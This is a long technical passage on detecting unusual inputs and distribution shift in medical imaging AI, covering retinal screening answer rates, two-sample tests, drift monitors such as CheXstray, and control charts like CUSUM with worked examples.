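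Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, studied models that outline organs or tumours in 3D scans. At 95% sensitivity, the best general-purpose detection method had a mean false-positive rate of 59%, and the best method designed for segmentation had 31%. They judged neither acceptable. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) reported in *On the Use of Mahalanobis Distance for Out-of-distribution Detection with Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* that the best layer for measuring the distance depends on the kind of anomaly, which is consistent with the strong results of the multi-layer version in OpenMIBOOD.

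Several newer papers replace the device's own classifier with a network trained to match medical images to text. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) adapts two of the OpenMIBOOD tasks to two such networks, one of which gave stronger and steadier results. A hospital that measures distances with an outside network therefore has to test that network too. *CLASP* (2026) adds a chest X-ray test similar to the problem of the nine-year-old's image. Its normal cases show healthy chests or pneumonia, and its unusual cases are images with other findings, children's chest X-rays, and everyday photographs.

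The choice of unusual cases can make a test too easy or a poor match for clinical use. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for its detector on 50 normal MRI images and 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical images. The only error was a false alarm. The detector missed none of the 50 unusual images, but with so few, its true miss rate could still be around 6%. The paper also acknowledges that the test had no harder cases, such as brain CT or damaged MRI slices. For datasets with two classes, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* treats healthy images as normal and diseased ones as near OOD inputs. In a device meant to find disease, a detector that did well on this test and blocked the inputs it flagged would refuse results to the patients who most needed them.

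There is less evidence for signals such as the electrocardiogram (ECG). *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (2025) studies filters for wearable monitors. These filters must fit on a small chip and catch both noise and heart conditions that the classifier was not trained on. The paper compares six kinds of filter, each limited to 512,000 parameters, on two collections of recordings. Deep SVDD had the best trade-off between detection and size. It trains a network to place normal signals close to one central point, then flags any signal that lands far from it. This is again a research model, and noise is a larger part of the problem than in radiology because the wearer moves about all day.

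### Should a detector find inputs that differ, or inputs on which the device errs?

OpenMIBOOD counts a detector as right when it flags an image from outside the normal set, even if the classifier labelled that image correctly. This can penalise a method for accepting a correct answer. The surgery classifier has a class for frames without an instrument, and it assigned images of bowel polyps to that class with more confidence than it had on its normal frames. Confidence-based methods therefore scored badly, although "no instrument" was the correct answer for 990 of the 1,000 polyp images.

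*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that building detectors from classifiers is a mistake, because a classifier's uncertainty shows whether it is unsure which known label applies, while a detector needs to establish whether the input comes from a different source. A classifier will be uncertain about an ambiguous but ordinary X-ray, and may not be uncertain about a strange one.

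Others hold that the harm to people comes from wrong answers. *TrustLoRA* (2025) points out that, under the usual definition, a perfect OOD detector still accepts every misclassified case from a known class. If a chest device misses pneumonia on an ordinary adult X-ray, the OOD detector is right not to flag the image. The alternative is failure detection, which accepts a case only if it belongs to a known class and the model has classified it correctly.

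A method can be good at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs but bad at detecting errors, or the reverse. On medical images, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based methods were better at identifying OOD inputs and confidence-based methods were better at identifying errors. Adding a feature-based detector could even lower the accuracy of the remaining results. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), a general study of image classifiers, also found that OOD detectors were poorly suited to finding errors.

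An invented example shows how a good detector can lower accuracy. Suppose a device reads 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 come from a new, sharper scanner. It makes 2 mistakes on those 100 images and 45 on the other 900, so its overall accuracy is 95.3%. A detector that flags exactly the 100 new images has a perfect AUROC of 1, but it rejects 98 correct answers and catches only 2 of the 47 mistakes. Accuracy on the remaining 900 images is 95.0%. A confidence check that flags a different set of 100 images, including 30 of the mistakes and 10 images from the new scanner, raises accuracy on the accepted images to 98.1%. Yet this check is useless for recognising the new scanner, because it flags a tenth of the images from each source.

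Real segmentation models show the same mismatch. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) scored the overlap between a model's outlines and the correct ones from 0 to 1. The median score was usually around 0.9 for familiar data, but the model failed on several familiar scans of kidney tumours and of lungs with Covid, and it outlined some scans from shifted data well. *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2023) proposes judging detectors by the expected drop in the model's performance on new data when it can reject cases. This measure doesn't require deciding where "normal" ends, and a detector gains little by rejecting scans that the model handles well.

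What a detector should flag depends on whether the device could give a correct answer. A device that outputs ten chest scores cannot be right about a knee, so detecting that the image is different also detects an error. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (2024) recommends always flagging a slide whose true label is outside the classifier's list. If only the appearance has changed, it recommends making the classifier robust to the change or flagging the slides it gets wrong. Gutbrod and colleagues put more weight on detecting changed appearance, because medical training data are often too scarce to make a model robust. In their test, the multi-layer Mahalanobis distance recognised every brain scan from the held-back scanner without a false alarm. If a device withheld results for every flagged scan, a hospital using that scanner would get none, even if the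 classifier read its scans perfectly well.

Unusual inputs are also easier to test for than device errors. A developer can set up a detector of unusual inputs with only normal images, whereas measuring failure detection requires confirmed diagnoses for many cases the device got wrong. Using an adult device on a nine-year-old's image is also outside the label, even if the result is correct. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* suggests combining the two kinds of score to offset each other's weaknesses.

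### How often do retinal screening devices give an answer?

Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* lists three systems with FDA approval and several with the European CE mark. They screen for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The checks they run before giving a result mostly assess image quality, so how often they give one reveals little about how they would handle the wrong kind of image.

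The first of these systems was IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. In its pivotal trial of 900 patients, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*). *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports an answer rate of 96.1%. Trial staff could dilate a patient's pupils with drops if the first photographs were poor.

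The same device, IDx-DR, gave a result far less often in an ordinary clinic, where trained assistants photographed 875 patients with diabetes. The assistants could not get an image through the undilated pupil in 10.5% of patients, and IDx-DR could not analyse 26.1%. It therefore gave a result for between 63% and 74% of patients, depending on whether the 26.1% includes the 10.5%.

Google's system had similar problems in Thailand. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied its use at 11 clinics and found that it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) in the first six months. Many of the clinics could not darken the room enough for patients' pupils to widen, so the photographs came out dim. Nurses had worked with such photographs before, but the system had a strict quality threshold.

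A later deployment in India had a much higher answer rate and a much weaker gate. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, first compared three commercial programs and then installed the best one at a health centre in Punjab. They sealed the windows of the examination room and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes. Human graders separately decided which of the 686 eyes had readable images. The paper's percentages correspond to these counts:

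| | Program accepted | Program refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders: readable | 636 | 0 | 636 |
| Graders: unreadable | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Total | 682 | 4 | 686 |

The program's answer rate was 99.4% by these counts (the paper rounds it to 99.5%), and it never rejected a readable eye. But it caught only 4 of the 50 eyes that graders considered unreadable, or 8%. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.69 for agreement about readability (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the counts give about 0.14. A hospital comparing products by answer rate alone would rank this program well above the one in Thailand, even though it accepted nearly all the unreadable eyes.

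Definitions of "unreadable" differ too. Duggal and colleagues required at least 80% of the image to be visible, with a clear view of the blood vessels up to their third branching. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, two people scored each image for quality, and an image counted as ungradable if they disagreed about whether it was gradable. The studies also count different things (patients in the IDx-DR clinic, images in Thailand and eyes in Punjab), so a patient with one unreadable eye lowers these rates by different amounts.

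Many accuracy figures leave out refused cases. A scoping review cited in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* found nearly 31 studies that had excluded ungradable images. In a test of Google's ARDA program at a mobile clinic in Western Australia, 14 of 188 photographs were ungradable and 135 showed no disease that needed referral. The reported specificity of 94.81% is 128 out of 135, which excludes the ungradable photographs. Eyes On Eyecare (2025), a trade publication, reports that a meta-analysis of EyeArt, another released system, found a pooled sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%. It also reports the researchers' concern that studies handled ungradable images inconsistently. Studies that count ungradable images as positive results will tend to report a lower specificity than studies that drop them.

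### What a refusal costs the patient

A patient whose image is rejected may only need a second photograph. If that fails too, staff can use dilating drops, which blur the patient's vision for a few hours, or send the patient to an eye specialist. In Thailand, Beede and colleagues found that patients with rejected images might have to travel to another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw nothing wrong in the photograph. Patients without a car or paid leave may not go.

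How many patients actually go makes a large difference. Take 100 people with retinopathy and a device with IDx-DR's trial sensitivity of 87.2%, and suppose it refuses 26 of them, as in the ordinary clinic. It will correctly flag about 64 or 65 of the remaining 74. If all 26 refused patients then see a specialist who finds the disease, the programme detects about 91 of the 100. If none of them go, it detects about 65. (This assumes that the device is equally sensitive in both settings.)

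The follow-up in Punjab suggests that attendance can be very low. Duggal and colleagues referred 64 people and reached 28 by phone. Only 9 had gone for an examination, 5 of them to places without eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. These patients had a positive finding, so people who are told only that their photograph failed might be even less inclined to travel.

Accepting an unreadable image can also harm patients, who may go home falsely reassured. Of the 50 eyes in Punjab that the graders could not read, 21 had a cataract, a clouding of the lens that surgery can treat. The program accepted the images of all 21. If it had refused them, those patients would have had to make a journey, but a doctor might have found the cataracts.

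## How can a change be detected when no single case looks unusual?

An input gate misses a change in the proportions of familiar kinds of images. One such change is subgroup shift, in which a maker validates a device on a mixed population and a clinic then uses it mostly on one part of that population. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) studied subgroup shift in retinal screening in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. They formally define it as a shift in which every image from the clinic could have come from the validation data, but some kinds of images are more likely at the clinic than in that data.

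One study used 130,486 retinal photographs of 31,805 patients, collected at several hospitals in California, and trained a research model to grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. Grades 2 and above count as referable disease. The model's sensitivity for referable disease was 0.66 overall but ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups.

| Group | Share of test images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
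|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American | 70% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| White | 11% | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| African descent | 8% | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Asian | 5% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Indian | 5% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Multi-racial | 1% | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Native American | 1% | 0.50 | 0.96 |

In a clinic with only White patients, this model would find about 54 of every 100 people with referable disease instead of 66, although each photograph would resemble thousands in the validation data. The lowest sensitivity in the table, for Native American patients, is uncertain because the reported accuracy implies that only about 45 of their 261 images showed referable disease. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65. Koch and colleagues say that they built the model to study shifts and that it is not fit for clinical use.

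Koch and colleagues compare the images directly because hospitals often don't record the attributes that matter, or nobody knows which ones they are. A clinic that records ethnicity could detect a change in ethnic mix by counting the patients in each group.

### The logic of a two-sample test

A two-sample test compares a group of reference cases with a group of recent ones. The null hypothesis is that both groups come from the same distribution. The software computes a statistic that tends to be larger when the groups differ, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a chosen significance level, usually 0.05, the software raises an alarm.

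At that level, about 5% of tests raise an alarm when nothing has changed. A clinic that ran an independent test every week would get two or three false alarms a year, unless it used a stricter rule for repeated tests. The detection rate, or statistical power, is the share of tests that raise an alarm when a shift has occurred.

### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the device's outputs

The simplest of the three methods in the retinal study uses only the scores that the device already produces. For each class c, the software computes the share of reference cases with a score of s or less, F_ref(s), and the same share for recent cases, F_rec(s). The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

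t_c = maxₛ |F_ref(s) − F_rec(s)|

The null hypothesis for each class is that its scores have the same distribution in both groups. Suppose 80% of reference images score 0.2 or less for moderate disease, compared with 68% of recent images, and this is the largest gap at any score. The statistic is the size of that gap, 0.12. With 500 images in each group, a gap of more than about 0.086 is significant at the 5% level.

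A model with five grades needs five such tests, and if each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each test uses a 1% level. This raises the gap needed for an alarm to about 0.103, which the example still exceeds. The correction is conservative because the five scores of one image add up to 1 and so tend to change together.

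*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of reducing images to a few numbers before testing them for a shift. On small pictures of digits and everyday objects, the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best. However, tests on these outputs will miss a change in a clinic's patients that doesn't affect the outputs.

### Maximum mean discrepancy with a learned kernel

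Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the images by means of a kernel, a function k that gives a high number for similar images and a low one for dissimilar images. With m reference images x and m recent images y, the estimate is

MMD = 1/(m(m − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} [k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ)]

The statistic is the average similarity within the reference group, plus the average similarity within the recent group, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. If these averages are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.58, the result is 0.08. If both groups come from the same distribution (the null hypothesis, P = Q), images are on average as similar to the other group as to their own, so the expected value is 0.

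To judge whether 0.08 is large, the software runs a permutation test. It pools all the images, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the statistic. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value of at least 0.08.

The result depends heavily on the kernel. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) explains that simple kernels often make two different distributions of complex data look nearly the same, and it proposes building the kernel with a neural network. In the version that Koch and colleagues used, the network f turns each image into 128 numbers, and the kernel is

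k(x, y) = [(1 − δ) g_a(f(x), f(y)) + δ] g_b(x, y)

Here g_a and g_b are Gaussian functions, which equal 1 for identical inputs and fall towards 0 as the inputs get further apart. One compares the network's features and the other compares the pixels, while δ sets how much the pixel comparison counts on its own. Training adjusts the network to maximize the MMD between reference and recent images. The software must then run the test on images held back from training, because a network can find differences between any two sets of images it was trained on.

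### A classifier that tells recent cases from reference cases

The remaining method, described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), trains a classifier to distinguish reference images from recent ones. The software labels every reference image 0 and every recent image 1, shuffles them, and sets some aside. It trains the classifier on the rest, then measures its accuracy on the images set aside. If P = Q, the labels are arbitrary and the classifier can only guess, so its expected accuracy is 50%. Under this null hypothesis, the number of correct answers on n set-aside images follows a binomial distribution with n trials and a success probability of ½.

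Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the power of this test. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and the significance level is α, then

power ≈ Φ[(ε√n − ½Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − ε²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the 5% level, a classifier that is right 60% of the time needs about 153 test images, counting both groups. At 55% it needs about 617, and at 51% about 15,500. Halving the classifier's advantage over guessing roughly quadruples the number of images.

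Koch and colleagues use a slightly different statistic, which keeps the strength of each prediction. They subtract the average logit for the recent images from the average logit for the reference images, and obtain the p-value from a permutation test:

t = (1/m) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ f(yⱼ)

As Rabanser and colleagues point out, after an alarm staff can look at the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the recent group, which may show what has changed. But the clinic has to collect enough recent images to train the classifier as well as to run the test, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov method needs them only for the test.

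### How many images, and how many weeks?

Koch and colleagues simulated each shift by filling the recent group with a single kind of patient or image. They repeated every test many times and counted how often it raised an alarm. The classifier did best overall. With 500 training images and 500 test images from each group, it detected every shift to images of merely adequate quality and every shift to patients with other eye diseases, such as cataract or glaucoma.

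The table converts their results into weeks for a clinic that screens 100 patients a week. It counts one photograph per patient because the tests assume independent images, and two photographs of the same person are not independent.

| Recent group consists only of | Training images | Test images | Detection rate | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs too poor to interpret | 100 | 50 | 100% | 1.5 |
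| White patients | 100 | 500 | 100% | 6 |
| Adequate-quality photographs | 500 | 500 | 100% | 10 |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 500 | 500 | 100% | 10 |
| Patients of African descent, or Asian patients | 500 | 500 | 100% | 10 |
| Latin American patients | 2,000 | 500 | Nearly 100% | 25 |
| Women | 30,000 | 500 | 79% | 305 |

Photographs too poor to interpret were the easiest change to detect. The reference data contained none, so about 150 images from each group were enough, and an input gate that checks quality should stop many such photographs anyway. The shift to Latin American patients was hard to detect because they already made up 70% of the data. A shift to women only would take the clinic almost six years to detect. People cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and with 1,000 training images the classifier raised an alarm in only 4% of tests, which is what chance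 would produce. Missing this shift would have done little harm here, since the model's sensitivity was 0.66 for both sexes.

The other two methods were weaker on most shifts. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images, the learned kernel detected 42% of the shifts to adequate quality, while the classifier detected all of them. The kernel method had to use images of 96 by 96 pixels instead of 512 by 512, because comparing every pair of images takes so much memory. The lower resolution doesn't explain the gap, because the classifier still detected 98% of these shifts with the smaller images. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests matched the classifier for patients with other eye diseases, and 100 test images were enough. Since this method needs no recent images for training, the clinic could get a result after one week instead of ten.

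False alarms stayed close to the chosen 5% of tests for all three methods. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, had also found classifier tests promising on both microscope slides and retinal photographs. But the choice of classifier matters. When the 2024 study replaced its large network with a four-layer one, detection of the quality shift fell from 100% to 18%.

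The waiting times would probably be longer in a real clinic. The simulated change is complete and sudden, whereas most clinics would see one group grow from, say, 20% to 40% of patients. Koch and colleagues found that detection rates fell as they weakened the quality shift. They recommend testing the methods on real shifts encountered by a released device before using them in live monitoring.

### Outputs and image features detect different changes

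In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues varied the proportion of each patient group in sets of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, rather than replacing all the patients. They compared Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the device's outputs with fixed-kernel maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests on image features.

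The output tests were better at detecting prevalence shift, in which a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same as before. They were much worse at detecting covariate shift, in which the images change but a given image still implies the same diagnosis. On chest X-rays, they detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women, no better than chance. With 250 mammography examinations, the output tests detected 25% of the changes in the mix of scanners, while most of the feature tests detected at least 80%.

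The features have to come from a suitable network, because a device's own network can miss changes unrelated to its task, such as the smoke in the gallbladder videos. Roschewitz and colleagues got better results from networks trained without diagnostic labels. Using these networks, they detected 85% of the changes in the proportion of women with 250 chest X-rays, and all of them with 1,000. This is far fewer than the 30,000 in the retinal study, probably because a chest X-ray shows differences in anatomy between the sexes. A network trained on everyday photographs was sometimes better than one trained on X-rays or mammograms.

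Since no one knows in advance what kind of shift will occur, the researchers run both tests and apply the Bonferroni correction to all the p-values together. With 1,000 images, the combined test detected nearly every kind of shift they tried more than 80% of the time. Its false-alarm rate stayed around 5%, except on the mammograms, where it was slightly higher.

### Identifying the kind of shift

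After an alarm, the right response depends on the cause. A simple recalibration can often correct the scores if a disease has become more common, but it can make the device considerably worse if a new scanner has changed the images. In that case, the maker needs to adjust the images or retrain the model instead. Roschewitz and colleagues propose a procedure for telling these cases apart without new diagnoses.

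The software estimates from the device's outputs how common the disease is among recent patients. Suppose 10% of the reference patients had pneumonia and the estimate for recent patients is 20%. The software then resamples the reference data so that 20% of the cases have pneumonia, and compares the image features again. If the difference has disappeared, the software attributes the shift to prevalence alone. If it remains, the images themselves have changed (a covariate shift), and the software compares the outputs again. If the outputs differed before resampling but no longer do, it reports both kinds of shift. Otherwise it reports only a covariate shift.

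With 500 recent images, the procedure correctly identified an average of 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of scanner shifts. Combined shifts were harder to identify. With 1,000 images, it identified 85% of them overall, but only 75% when the proportion of women and the prevalence of pneumonia changed together in one of the two chest X-ray collections. The retinal clinic would need five weeks to collect 500 images, whereas a radiology department that takes 500 chest X-rays a day would need one day. The procedure does not require training on recent images.

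The hospital that took over an intensive-care unit would probably have a combined shift, because bedside X-rays look different and the patients are sicker. The procedure could detect both kinds of shift, but it couldn't show whether the change in appearance came from the equipment or the patients. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding metadata to distinguish these causes.

### Monitors that combine several signals

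CheXstray, a monitor developed at Microsoft and Stanford, combines metadata, image features and outputs in one number. Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, compare the examinations from the last 30 days with reference data and move this window forward by one day at a time. For each signal i, such as patient age, X-ray view or the score for pneumonia, the software computes a measure of difference ψᵢ. The measures have different scales, so the software standardises them before adding them up:

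MMC = Σᵢ αᵢ (ψᵢ − ζᵢ) / ηᵢ

MMC stands for multi-modal concordance. ζᵢ and ηᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the measure for signal i over windows from the reference period, and αᵢ is the signal's weight. If three equally weighted signals are 8, 5 and 2 standard deviations above their usual level, the combined value is 5. CheXstray reverses the sign, so its combined value falls when the data change. It gives more weight to signals that moved together with the model's accuracy in the validation data. Setting these weights requires confirmed diagnoses at the start but not during monitoring.

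Soin and colleagues tested the monitor on Spanish chest X-rays from 2014, to which they added images that the model was not built for. When they added side views to the usual frontal ones, the model's AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the monitor's score fell to about −4. With only side views, the AUROC was about 0.75 and the monitor's score about −8. In another test, they added three children's X-rays, without any metadata, for every original examination, and the score again fell sharply. The children's images came from a different collection, so some of that drop may reflect their source and not the patients' age.

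In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) tested a successor, MMC+, on a naturally occurring change. They used all 90,581 adult chest X-ray studies that they could retrieve from Massachusetts General Hospital for July 2019 to June 2021, which included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In the reference data, from the last three months of 2019, 28% of images came from portable machines and 14% came from inpatients. In the following 18 months, those shares were 51% and 28%.

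MMC+ measures the distance between two distributions instead of using a hypothesis test. It also subtracts the distance that normally separates two random samples from the reference data. A higher value means a larger difference. Merkow and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 10 before looking for drift. They derived it from Cantelli's inequality, a general limit on how often a quantity can rise far above its mean, aiming for at most one false alarm per 100 windows.

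If the change began on 10 March 2020, when Massachusetts declared a state of emergency, MMC+ missed 27 of the 479 later windows and raised no false alarm in the 234 earlier ones. The results for other assumed start dates imply that the 27 missed windows were consecutive, so the alarm came about four weeks after the declaration. Some delay is unavoidable with a 30-day window because at first it contains mostly images from before the change. A 15-day window reacts faster but gives noisier readings.

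The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 69 of the 234 earlier windows end after the reference period, and neighbouring windows share almost all their images. At one window a day, the test covers about ten quiet weeks and one very large change at a single hospital. Several of the paper's authors work for Microsoft, which develops monitoring products, and some of them have applied for a patent that covers parts of the method.

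Merkow and colleagues also ran two monitors based on p-values on the same data, and both raised frequent alarms even when little had changed. Sample size explains much of this. A 30-day window held about 4,300 images and the reference data 14,936, so a gap of only 0.024 would be significant in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a single score. A real difference that small may have no practical importance. A distance measure avoids this problem, but it has no built-in false-alarm rate, so somebody has to choose and check the threshold.

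An alarm is easier to investigate when the separate signals stay visible. In Boston, the share of X-rays taken from front to back, which makes the heart look larger, rose from under 20% to over 40% by mid-2020. Over the same period, the model became worse at recognising enlarged hearts, though its accuracy for some other findings improved. Once a change has settled, the hospital can stop the alarm by choosing new reference data. This resets only the monitor, so the hospital should check the device's accuracy on the new mix before accepting that mix as normal.

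### One monitor per site

Pooling data from many hospitals gives a test more images but can hide a change at one of them. If bedside images rise from 10% to 50% at one of ten equally large hospitals, their share of the pooled data rises only from 10% to 14%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for each site and a step that combines their signals. It tests this in a simulation with breast cancer images, using a model that predicts whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate the tumour.

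Differences can be just as large within one hospital. In the data from Massachusetts General, MMC+ rose and stayed high in the emergency department. In an outpatient operating room, X-rays declined in number, stopped for 50 days, and then resumed without a lasting change.

Some newer systems use the monitor to decide when to retrain the model. *Robust by Design* (Daouk, Becker and colleagues, 2026) combines several measures of image features with the model's uncertainty to decide when a classifier of kidney biopsy images should learn from new data. In a regulated device, such retraining would need an authorised change plan or a new filing.

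Inputs much simpler than images can also be monitored. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, that uses 48 items from patients' records to predict who will need hospital care within a year. In mid-2023, Clalit's live monitor detected a shift in one of these items, the latest blood level of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. To estimate the effect on the predictions, the team reran the model at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without correcting the shifted values.

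## How is an alarm threshold set and tested before anyone relies on it?

A detector or monitor produces a number, and someone has to decide how extreme that number must be to raise an alarm. Statistical process control, a set of methods from manufacturing, is now a common starting point for medical AI. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) explains that these methods separate common-cause variation, the predictable scatter of a system working as intended, from special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change. A stricter threshold means fewer alarms from ordinary scatter but a longer delay before the alarm after a real change.

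### Which cases define normal?

The reference data determine how much scatter counts as ordinary, so a mistake in them affects every later alarm. They should include every kind of case the device may properly receive. Even then, a single limit can flag normal cases in some groups more often than in others. Suppose a gate flags chest X-rays with a low similarity score. After rescaling, the scores in each group are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for upright images and −2 for bedside images. If a tenth of the images come from the bedside, a limit of −3.3 flags 1% of all normal images, but almost 10% of the bedside images and only 0.05% of the upright ones. Most false alarms therefore concern bedside patients, who are the sickest.

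Separate limits for each group avoid this. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) used them in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* because scores varied strongly between types of tissue. The slides were of mouse liver and came from drug research, not patient care. The researchers' system classified 0.16% of diseased tissue as healthy and 0.35% of healthy tissue as diseased. The healthy samples with the most unusual scores had little stored glycogen or came from the squashed edge of the tissue, neither of which is a disease.

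The number of reference cases also limits how precisely a developer can set the false-alarm rate. When a developer sets a 1% threshold from 1,000 reference images, only ten lie beyond it, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.7% of images.

A stream monitor also needs reference data from enough days to cover regular changes. If a hospital collects the data only in summer, the usual winter rise in pneumonia may trigger an alarm. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting each reading from known influences such as the season, then monitoring how far the actual reading differs from the prediction. They also advise the monitoring team to follow hospital announcements so that it knows about planned policy changes in advance.

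Someone should also check the reference data for improper use. If the image router has for years sent children's X-rays to a device meant for adults, a reference set from those years will make such images look normal.

### The three-sigma chart

The simplest control chart raises an alarm when a reading x falls outside the range

μ − 3σ ≤ x ≤ μ + 3σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the readings under normal conditions. If the readings are independent and Gaussian, 0.27% of normal readings fall outside these limits, so the average run length without a change is 1/0.0027, or about 370 readings. With one reading a day, that is roughly a year. But the first false alarm can come at any time, and the chance of at least one within 365 days is 63%.

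The standard deviation has to match the kind of reading. An average of n independent images varies less than a single image:

σ_day = σ_image / √n

With 100 images a day, the limits for the daily average should be ten times narrower than those for one image. An estimate of σ from 30 reference days is typically off by about 13%. If it is 13% too low, the chart will raise a false alarm every 110 days on average instead of every 370.

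The chart reacts slowly to small changes because it judges each reading separately. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, calculates that the chart takes 44 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Detection is faster with extra rules, such as triggering an alarm when two of three consecutive readings lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, but the chapter warns that these rules also make false alarms much more frequent.

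### How CUSUM adds up small deviations

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total, so several small deviations in the same direction can add up to an alarm. The software first converts each reading to standard deviations from the mean, z = (x − μ)/σ. It then updates one sum for upward shifts and another for downward shifts, both starting at 0:

C⁺ᵢ = max(0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k)

C⁻ᵢ = max(0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ − zᵢ − k)

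The allowance k is the largest deviation a reading can have without increasing either sum. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds the decision limit h.

Suppose the daily average similarity score for a chest X-ray device has a mean of 0.900 and a standard deviation of 0.010. From day 4, the router also forwards a few knee images each day, which lower the average. The hospital uses k = 0.5 and h = 4.

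| Day | Daily average | z | Calculation | C⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.904 | 0.4 | 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.893 | −0.7 | 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.902 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.886 | −1.4 | 0 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.882 | −1.8 | 0.9 + 1.8 − 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.894 | −0.6 | 2.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.879 | −2.1 | 2.3 + 2.1 − 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 0.885 | −1.5 | 3.9 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 4.9 |

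No daily average falls below the three-sigma limit of 0.870, but the downward sum passes 4 on day 8, the fifth day with knee images. The upward sum stays at 0 throughout.

The textbook chapter also gives a formula for estimating the new mean after a downward alarm:

new mean ≈ μ − σk − σC⁻/N

N is the number of consecutive readings for which the sum has been above 0. Here N is 5, and the estimate is 0.900 − 0.005 − 0.0098, or about 0.885. Counting back five days also dates the change correctly to day 4, but this method doesn't always work. In the chapter's example, the change came at reading 8, but counting back from the alarm at reading 12 would date it to reading 2, because the sum had been above 0 since then.

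### Choosing k and h

The allowance k sets the size of shift the chart detects best. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends setting k to half the shift the user wants to detect. Among charts with the same run length when nothing has changed, this choice gives the shortest average delay in detecting that shift. The common default of k = 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation.

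The textbook chapter compares the two charts, using k = 0.5 and h = 5 for CUSUM. The table gives average run lengths, measured in number of readings.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
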